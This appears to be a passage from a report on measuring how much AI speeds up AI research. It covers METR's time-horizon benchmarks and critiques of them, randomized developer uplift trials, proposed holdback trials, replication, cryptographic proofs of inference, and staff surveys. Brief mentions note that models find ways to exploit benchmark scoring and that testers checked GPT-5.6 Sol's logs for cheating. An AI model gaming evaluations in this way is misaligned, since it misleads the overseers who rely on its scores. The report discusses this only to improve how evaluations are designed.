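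METR published a new suite in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that measurement is getting harder, even with the new suite. Longer tasks take more expert time to calibrate, better models find more ways to exploit the scoring, and some of the most important skills have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the update's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did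 worse than people.

### The dispute over METR's graph

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's original results. His complaint about realism starts from METR's own admissions that a program scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble hard real-world work, and no model at the time solved more than 30% of the messier half.

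Witkin is also concerned about leaked answers. Most of the suite's tasks longer than a minute come from a METR collection called HCAST, and he estimates that about a third of those have solutions online. Models could have read these solutions in training, so success on those tasks may reflect memory.

His harshest criticism is of METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR had 286 successful human attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR timed its own engineers on problems from their own codebase, they were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

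METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse under holistic grading than under automatic scoring. It also agrees that its human completion times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. In its view, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. When it runs open-source models on its private tasks, it requires the host to keep none of the data.

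METR's main defence is that a uniform error in the human times would not change the trend. If every time were ten times too long, the horizons would be too, but they would double just as fast. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true trend would be flatter.

Outsiders have been able to test part of this because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some corrections also go against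 Witkin. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the people who failed raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data to check. Witkin worries about the opposite error, but either one could change the doubling time. Testing for Witkin's would require timing the tasks again with people who know the work.

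*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation is close to what METR assumes, so the difference matters more for interpreting the history of the graph than for today's models.

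Together, the reanalyses show that Witkin's verdict is too harsh. The graph is decent evidence that models are improving quickly at well-specified software tasks, but poor evidence of the exact length of task that any new model can do.

### From test scores to research inside a company

A high benchmark score can go with a modest uplift. Agents had nearly solved CORE-Bench, yet in a small randomised trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people with an agent were only about twice as fast at this kind of task as people without one. The true speedup was probably somewhat larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts ran out of time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

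The gap also appears in figures from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own staff would take, the 5- to 18-fold speed advantage of METR's engineers over contractors could explain much of the difference, but it would still leave a factor of roughly 2 to 8.

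Benchmarks are also weakest at testing how well AI chooses research directions, because it may take months to learn whether a direction was worth taking. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so scores tend to cover the skills that improve fastest. Epoch's InnovationEval is a newer test of whether AI can automate AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives the early answer that it cannot.

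Outsiders also can't test some models. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, so the result for the early Mythos Preview appeared about two months after the test. METR skips other models for lack of time. Its list of recent models without a horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By the time a result appears, a company's researchers may already be using a better model.

Even with the same model, an outsider may get a weaker result than the company. METR limits each run's time and tokens, the units of text a model processes. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent $73 to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet through 45 CORE-Bench papers. A company can give a hard problem to thousands of agents and keep the best result. On RE-Bench, whether people or agents scored higher depended on the budget, so a model's score on a small budget can be a poor guide to its performance on a large one.

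### A secret test on internal models

A more useful benchmark would test the models a company uses internally on tasks the company has never seen. An independent organisation would write the tasks, ideally from recent unpublished research, and keep them secret until the test. It would use each set once and then publish it, so that others could judge whether the tasks were realistic and the grading fair. Some tasks would require judgement, such as picking the most promising of ten proposed experiments. Someone would then run all ten to check the answer.

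The model would attempt each task at several compute budgets, from one that a university could afford to the one the company gives its own agents. This would show how much of the score comes from using more compute. If the company wanted to keep its budgets secret, the testers could publish them as multiples of the lowest one. The testers would also need to check the logs for cheating and publish the score under each way of counting the cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

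Testers would still learn little about uplift from scoring the model alone. They would therefore randomly assign tasks to researchers without AI, researchers with the model, and the model by itself, and have graders mark the results without knowing who produced them. Some of the researchers should already know the codebase, because METR's own engineers were much faster than people unfamiliar with METR's code.

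In their proposals for measuring automation, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies use both research evaluations and randomised comparisons of people with AI, though they warn that the comparisons take significantly more effort. Paying the people would be expensive. METR paid its HCAST contractors $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, having three people each do a 40-hour task costs $6,000 to $12,000, and fifty such tasks cost $300,000 to $600,000 for a single comparison group. Researchers good enough to work at a leading AI company would charge far more. The company would also have to give the testers access to its unreleased model and agree in advance that they may publish a bad result.

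This test would settle the most modest of the four claims in the background section, that models can do research tasks, for both internal and public models. The comparison groups would also give an uplift figure for the tasks in the test. The test would not show what share of its research a company hands to AI or how fast the company's models improve.

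## Controlled experiments on people working with and without AI

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what the same person would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe both at once. Experimenters can get around this by randomly choosing who may use AI, or which tasks it may be used for. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without AI will have about equal skill and equally hard work, so any difference in results too large to be chance must come from the AI.

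Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is much less reliable than assigning AI at random. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not. Anthropic also gave Claude Code to 400 researchers chosen at random from those who had not yet adopted agents. Six months later, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had finished no more papers, counting both journal submissions and papers posted online. Part of the early adopters' lead may therefore reflect who adopts early, though six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

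The randomized comparison also has a weakness, because the control group could get AI elsewhere. A quarter of that group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered Claude Code, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment on experienced programmers is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It included 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

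Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens.

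Listing the tasks before the toss matters because earlier field experiments measured output by counting lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting a change into pieces. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although that difference may be due to chance.

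Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer on those done with AI than on those done without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them to about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of 1.5. METR considered this gap between felt and measured speed better established than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but it is far from the speedup the developers believed they had. The gap is a good reason to distrust company surveys in which staff answer much the same question, though the factor of 1.5 may not apply to other people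 and newer tools.

AI did not slow the developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. They seem to have had some idea of where AI would help more, even though they were badly wrong about how much.

### Why it may not generalise

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. Someone writing a small new program might well have gained from the same tools. The study covered maintenance of existing software, mostly in tasks of two hours or less, and AI research includes many other kinds of work.

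One participant, who maintains a web-browser engine written in JavaScript, has described his 19 tasks. One job that he had expected to take half an hour took more than four hours with AI. The agents ignored the style of the surrounding code and misread web standards, so he had to keep checking their work. He found some of the work more engaging with AI, but he didn't think it was faster. He had hardly used coding agents before, though he doubted his inexperience explained much. He saw more promise in running several agents in parallel, but in the trial he had worked on one task at a time.

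Another participant had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial, because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers declined to take part in METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, because they did not want to work without AI. It concludes that the new data gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping by then.

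The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on working time in either group.

Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, an uplift of 2.8. If he holds back the two long tasks, the trial finds no effect.

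METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI on a task. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR published the data, so outsiders could look for signs of how selection had affected the results. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These differences are in the direction METR suspected, but they are modest. They can't show how much selection affected the results, because the tasks developers held back may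 be unlike any they submitted.

METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It listed several possible design changes, including running shorter experiments at higher pay, assigning AI by person instead of by task, and giving everyone the same task.

In METR's November study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on the same AI research task. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

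Participants did not have to give up AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part, and they could not choose an easier task. But the 1.8 is only the gain from one model to another. Measuring uplift over no AI would require a further comparison of Opus 4.6 with unaided people on the same task. The task also has a clear score, the running time, and models tend to do best on tasks with clear scores.

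### A holdback trial inside an AI company

None of these trials measured uplift among researchers at AI companies. To measure that, a company would need to run a holdback trial, in which it withholds an AI tool from randomly chosen people, or for randomly chosen tasks or periods.

Large companies have taken part in randomised trials of AI tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. The trial found an average productivity gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. To run a similar trial now, an AI company would have to take away something its researchers use all day, which it could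 do in several ways.

| What the company randomises | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Covers a person's whole job | Those who rely most on AI may refuse, and people differ so much that the trial needs many of them |
| Tasks | Each person works both with and without AI | People may hold back tasks or leave them unfinished |
| Weeks | A whole team works under the same rule | People can save suitable work for a week with AI |
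| Access to the newest model | Everyone keeps some AI | Measures only the gain over the previous model |

Randomising access to the newest model looks like the most practical experiment. When a new internal model is ready, the company could draw lots to decide which teams get it first, while the others keep the old one for a few more weeks. This would also test the model that outsiders can't use. To measure the uplift from AI as a whole, the company could add a smaller trial in which researchers do some tasks with no AI. It should draw these tasks from its existing work queue, so that nobody can hold any back, and pay a bonus for finishing them.

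For each task, the company should record the researcher's forecast, the hours of active work, the compute used and whether the researcher finished. It should also count the hours colleagues spend reviewing the result, because a researcher could seem faster by passing work on to them. People who don't know whether the researcher used AI should grade the quality of the result. Value needs a separate measure, because someone can quickly finish many tasks that matter little. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, defining value by what a person, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

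Spillovers between the groups can bias the measured uplift in either direction. Researchers without AI still benefit from tools that colleagues built with it, which makes the uplift look too small. If the researchers with AI fill the queue for chips, those without it wait longer for their experiments, and the uplift looks too large. Randomising whole teams reduces the first problem, but the second remains as long as the teams share chips.

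Becker and colleagues warned that people's ability to work without AI may atrophy, so that part of a measured gain reflects a weaker comparison group. In that case, a trial would overstate how much faster researchers are than they were before they had AI, though it would still show what the company would lose if it switched its models off tomorrow.

### How many tasks it takes

Task times vary a great deal, and a trial must be large enough for the effect to stand out. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the time, because AI is more likely to divide times by some factor than to subtract a fixed number of minutes. The number of tasks needed in each group is then about

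n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²

where r is the uplift to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the log times. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one.

If σ = 1, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one. The trial then needs 15.68 / 0.0332, or about 472, tasks per group to detect a 1.2-fold uplift, but only about 33 per group to detect a twofold uplift.

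Forecasts of how long each task will take can reduce the number of tasks needed. METR collected these forecasts before randomly assigning tasks and used them to adjust for difficulty. The width of its 2025 interval implies that σ was only about 0.6 after this adjustment. At that value, detecting a 1.2-fold uplift takes about 170 tasks per group, and detecting a twofold uplift takes about 12.

If the company randomises people instead of tasks, it needs more tasks, because tasks done by the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose each person does ten tasks, and a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people. The company would then need 1.9 times as many tasks (1 + 9 × 0.1). With σ = 1, detecting a 1.2-fold uplift would take about 900 tasks, or 90 people, in each group. The total of about 180 people is more than the 130 who answered Anthropic's staff survey in March.

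Detecting an uplift also takes fewer tasks than measuring it precisely. With 33 tasks per group and σ = 1, an estimated uplift of 2 would have an interval from about 1.2 to 3.2. Narrowing that interval to within a factor of 1.2 either way would take about 231 tasks per group. But 33 per group would easily be enough to distinguish Kwa's uplift of 2.5 from Cotra's 10.

A company that believes its uplift is large can run such a trial with little extra staff time. If AI halves the time for a two-hour task, doing 33 of them without AI takes 33 extra hours, less than one person's working week. For tasks that take an unaided researcher a full week, the extra time is about 16 person-weeks, still small for a company with hundreds of researchers. A larger sample doesn't correct for refusal, though. If the tasks that gain most from AI never enter the trial, adding more of the others narrows the confidence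 interval but leaves the estimate too low.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a flawless trial measures uplift only on the tasks it includes, but acceleration also depends on what happens to the work afterwards. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. The study was not randomised, but it followed whole companies, which a trial on individual tasks can't do. The social scientists who started more projects without submitting more papers may have faced a similar delay.

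A shortage of chips may limit research at an AI company. A trial that gives AI to ten researchers out of a thousand hardly affects the queue for experiments, so those ten may get much more done. If all thousand have AI, they compete for the same chips, and each gains less than the ten did in the trial. Estimating overall progress from the trial result therefore also requires an economic model.

Detecting acceleration also requires comparing two periods, and a single trial covers only one. Suppose researchers were twice as productive with AI as without it both last year and this year. Each year's trial would show an uplift of 2, but the boost from AI would not have grown. The company would have to repeat the trial as its models improve, and Chan and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill. Using some of the same people and the same kinds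 of tasks each time would help.

### Trusting a trial that a company runs itself

A company could run five trials and publish only the one it likes. Chan and colleagues point out that either result could embarrass it. People with AI doing far better than AI alone could undercut the marketing of AI agents, while AI alone coming out ahead could alarm the public. An outsider would therefore want the company to register a plan before each trial, in a public registry that records the date. The plan would fix how the company selects tasks, how many it will include, which outcomes count and how it will analyse the results. It would also commit the company to publishing whatever it finds.

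An outside witness should control the randomisation. The company would send a final list of coded tasks, and the witness would randomly assign each one to be done with or without AI and keep a copy of the assignments. Nobody could then move a difficult task into the group without AI, or quietly drop one that went badly. The witness would also need to know who had refused to take part, and to check a sample of screen recordings or logs for forbidden use of AI. In its first trial, METR checked 54 recordings of no-AI tasks and found such use in 3.

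Outsiders would also need the raw data, with one row for each task that entered the draw, including those that nobody finished. Companies may resist releasing it. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment, it said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and descriptions of research tasks could easily count as such information. But a company could replace the descriptions with codes and still publish the forecasts, assignments, times and grades, which would be enough for anyone to recalculate the uplift. Readers would have to rely on the witness to judge whether the tasks were typical of the company's research, so the witness should at least be free to say whether the company withheld anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to disclose both in its assessment of Anthropic, though it found some of the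 redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

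## Published results and cryptographic proofs that can be checked without the model

A holdback trial needs the company's cooperation, but outsiders can often check a finished result without it. Mathematicians can check a proof, and anyone with the right machine can time a faster program. It is harder to check whether AI sped up the research, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a company publishes six improvements to its training methods in one year and twelve in the next, and credits AI for the difference. Even if outsiders reran all eighteen and found that every one worked, they wouldn't know whether the company had also doubled its staff, had kept half of the first year's improvements secret, or would have found the same twelve without AI.

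The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For decades the best methods took time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and extended it, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Anthropic then used a model to write out the main results for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and published the files, so outsiders can check the mathematics without trusting Anthropic. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

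Readers do have to trust the paper's account of how the discovery happened. According to that account, an Anthropic employee had the model investigate open problems in cryptography, and the session that produced the algorithm used 16 million output tokens and no human input. The account doesn't include how many other sessions failed, and readers can't work that out from the proof. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the successful session would have cost $400. If it was the only success in a thousand such sessions, the discovery cost $400,000.

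Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had earlier tried similar approaches, starting from different algebraic identities, without success. So the model found something that two leading experts had looked for and missed. This is one clue about what would have happened without AI, but we can't tell from it how many more years people would have needed.

### AlphaEvolve's algorithms and Google's savings

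AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a good test case in AI research itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The user normally supplies the evaluator, so the method suits problems where a program can score the answer.

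Some of the results are public algorithms. The best-known example uses 48 multiplications to compute the product of two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Anyone can expand the published formulas and confirm that they give the right product.

Google also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that a 23% speed-up of one important piece of low-level code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Google published the scheduling rule, which is a few lines long. But outsiders couldn't check either figure, because the 0.7% depends on the mix of jobs in Google's data centres and the 1% depends on how Google trains Gemini. Surveys such as *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) list data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's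 uses, but they repeat Google's account without independently confirming it.

Even if the figures are exactly right, they show little acceleration, because a training run that takes 1% less time is only about 1.01 times as fast. Google's claim about uplift matters more here. It said AlphaEvolve had cut the work of optimising such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Checking this would require knowing how long Google's engineers would have taken on the same code without AlphaEvolve.

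The published algorithms also don't show the human work behind them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics put significant effort over many months into working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. Someone who checks only the final program could easily credit the system with this work.

### Records that anyone can rerun

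Public contests in training small models come closer to the main work of AI companies. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as quickly as they can to a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. They publish their code and logs, and must repeat the run often enough to rule out luck. The record fell from an initial 45 minutes to under three by late 2025. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a three-minute run costs about $1.20, so a sceptic can afford to repeat it many times.

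AI contributed to some of these records. The contest's list credits one record jointly to a human contributor and an AI system from the startup Hiverge. Anyone with the necessary chips can rerun the code and confirm the time, which they can't do with Anthropic's in-house test of speeding up a small training program. But they can't learn from the joint credit which changes the AI proposed, or how many of its other proposals failed.

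Because the records are dated, they can be used to estimate a rate of progress. But people were largely responsible for the fifteenfold gain up to late 2025, so another rapid series of records would not by itself be evidence that AI was contributing. The records might come from new entrants, or from someone using a technique from a recent paper. A better test would give human and AI entrants the same starting code and the same compute, and log every attempt.

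It is also hard to know how much a record on a small model matters to a company training a huge one. Some improvements carry over. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, worked well in the speedrun, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train far larger models. Other improvements may help only at the model size where people found them, and testing them on a larger model takes an expensive training run.

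### Repeating the work later

When a company describes research it did with an internal model, outsiders can't try to repeat the work until the company releases the model or someone publishes an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) of similar strength. The replication would use the same starting code, tools and compute budget as the original. The replicators could count what companies tend to leave out, such as failed attempts and hours of human help. If they also had people do the task without AI, they could estimate how much the model helped.

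*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system based on the same principle as AlphaEvolve. Its developers tested it with open-weight models about five months after Google announced AlphaEvolve, and it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. So the approach works outside Google and without Google's models. The four misses are harder to interpret, since they could come from weaker models, less compute or unpublished details of Google's setup.

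The main problem with waiting is that the answer describes an old model. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, then after a six-month delay the company's newest models can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. A replication that found a modest uplift might be correct but badly out of date, and a government relying on it would get its warning six months late.

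Delay can also make a replication too easy, because later models may have been trained on the published discovery. Replicators can avoid this by using a model whose training data ends before the publication. They can also choose a new problem of the same kind, but then they are no longer repeating the same work.

The released model may also be less helpful than the internal one. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it disclosed that it would detect people using the model for "frontier LLM development" and silently make the answers worse. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible measure that sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An outsider trying to replicate Anthropic's AI research tasks with Fable could therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable on those tasks.

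### How to prove which model gave an answer

Users can see the switch to Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic chose to show it. Cryptography offers a way to check which model produced an answer without relying on the company's word, and without the company having to reveal the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) It works roughly like this:

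1. The company converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. AI chips normally round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers up, so the same prompt can give slightly different results each time. A proof needs a calculation with only one right answer.
2. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The commitment acts as a fingerprint. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later substitute different ones without failing the check.
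3. The model answers a prompt, and the company's software keeps the intermediate results of the calculation.
4. The software uses those results to make a proof that the committed weights lead from this prompt to this answer.
5. The user checks the proof on an ordinary computer, without the weights.

Random tests make it possible to check such a calculation without redoing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. A checker can pick a random column of numbers r, work out B × r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C × r. The two always match if C is correct, and if each entry of r is picked from two billion possible values, the chance of a match when C contains any error is at most one in two billion. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard way of computing A × B takes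 a trillion multiplications, while the check takes about 300 million.

This simple test still requires the checker to have A and B. FlashProve uses more elaborate random tests that work on committed data and also cover the steps between the matrix multiplications. The software must commit to its intermediate results before the random tests are revealed, so it can't tailor false results to pass them.

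### What the proofs cost

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to make the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an independent system from the company MoonMath.ai, which was tested on smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family.

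| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model tested | 400 billion weights | About 30 billion weights |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 106 to 477 MiB, for 4,096 tokens or more |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
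| What a proof covers by default | One token of the answer | The whole answer |

The time these proofs take has fallen very quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best proofs of this kind were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

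Neither system is ready for use in verifying a company's internal research. As Solberg points out, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices models usually make between likely next words, and it accepts a truncated answer as a complete one. Sable handles both problems, but each proof leaks a little information, and after about 19,000 proofs an attacker could reconstruct the model's weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public, which excludes internal models.

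The whole-number version of a model also behaves differently from the original. In Sable's main test, the two versions ranked the same next token first at only 86.3% of positions. A company that wanted to prove how its model had helped with research would therefore have to use the whole-number version from the start, and couldn't later make proofs for logs from the original.

Users also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Anthropic published all three, so outsiders can inspect them.

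Methods that use less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that check only a sample of the calculation and take milliseconds instead of minutes. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking the fingerprint requires running the model again, so an assessor with access to the weights could do it, but the public could not. Anthropic has also worked with Pattern Labs on servers that can prove they are running trustworthy software. This kind of check needs far less computation than a full proof, but it relies on trusting the hardware maker.

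### Why proof of authorship is not proof of acceleration

Proofs of inference could still help outside assessors. Constantin mentions that evaluators could use them to confirm that the model they test is the one a company serves to users, and the same check could work for the model its researchers use. A company could also publish a cryptographic commitment to an internal model's weights on the day its staff start using it. If it later claimed that this model had invented a new training method, it could prove that the description of the method came from those weights and not from a newer model.

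But the proof covers only the calculation from prompt to answer. If a researcher invented a training method, pasted it into the prompt and asked the model to write it out again, the proof that the model produced the text would be valid. It would also be valid for 10,000 lines of code that nobody used, or for one good idea published without the thousand bad ones the company left out. To find out whether an output mattered, someone has to test it, ideally against the ideas that people had at the time. To find out whether it saved time, they need to know how long the work would have taken without the model, which can't be learned from the model's calculations.

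More proofs wouldn't solve this. Solberg estimates that a proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so proving all 16 million tokens of the 3SUM session would cost about $250. Proofs for a larger model working with much longer texts would cost considerably more. If Anthropic also released the prompts, readers could see what help the model got. They still wouldn't know how many other sessions had failed, or when somebody would have found the algorithm without the model.

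## Staff surveys and internal records published by companies

The easiest way to learn how long work would have taken without AI is to ask the people who did it. Anthropic has asked its staff several times since late 2025.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, the document that describes the new model's abilities and risks. Most were among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code. The median estimate was a twofold uplift, and the mean was above three because a few people reported very large gains. With only 18 answers, changing one from 2 to 20 raises the mean by one point. Heavy users are also likely to be the people the tool helps most, so their answers probably overstate the uplift for the company as a whole.

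Chan and colleagues mention that Anthropic also asked whether the model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". None of the 18 thought it could. Such questions mattered more by February 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill. In that model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on tools and scaffolding. Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that catastrophic risk from the model automating research was very low, also cited a staff survey.

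METR reviewed the Risk Report's argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

The missing answer makes little statistical difference. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no, up to 17% of the staff could still answer yes (at 95% confidence), and with 15 answers the limit is 18%. The coarse answer options are a bigger problem, because someone who thinks a model is nowhere near replacing a junior colleague and someone who thinks it is almost there may both have to answer no. The share answering yes can therefore stay at zero through a year of rapid improvement.

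METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing and offer finer answer options, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

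Anthropic had already made some of these improvements in its March poll, which covered 130 people instead of 16 and produced a numerical estimate of uplift. The median estimate was fourfold. The poll also asked about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway.

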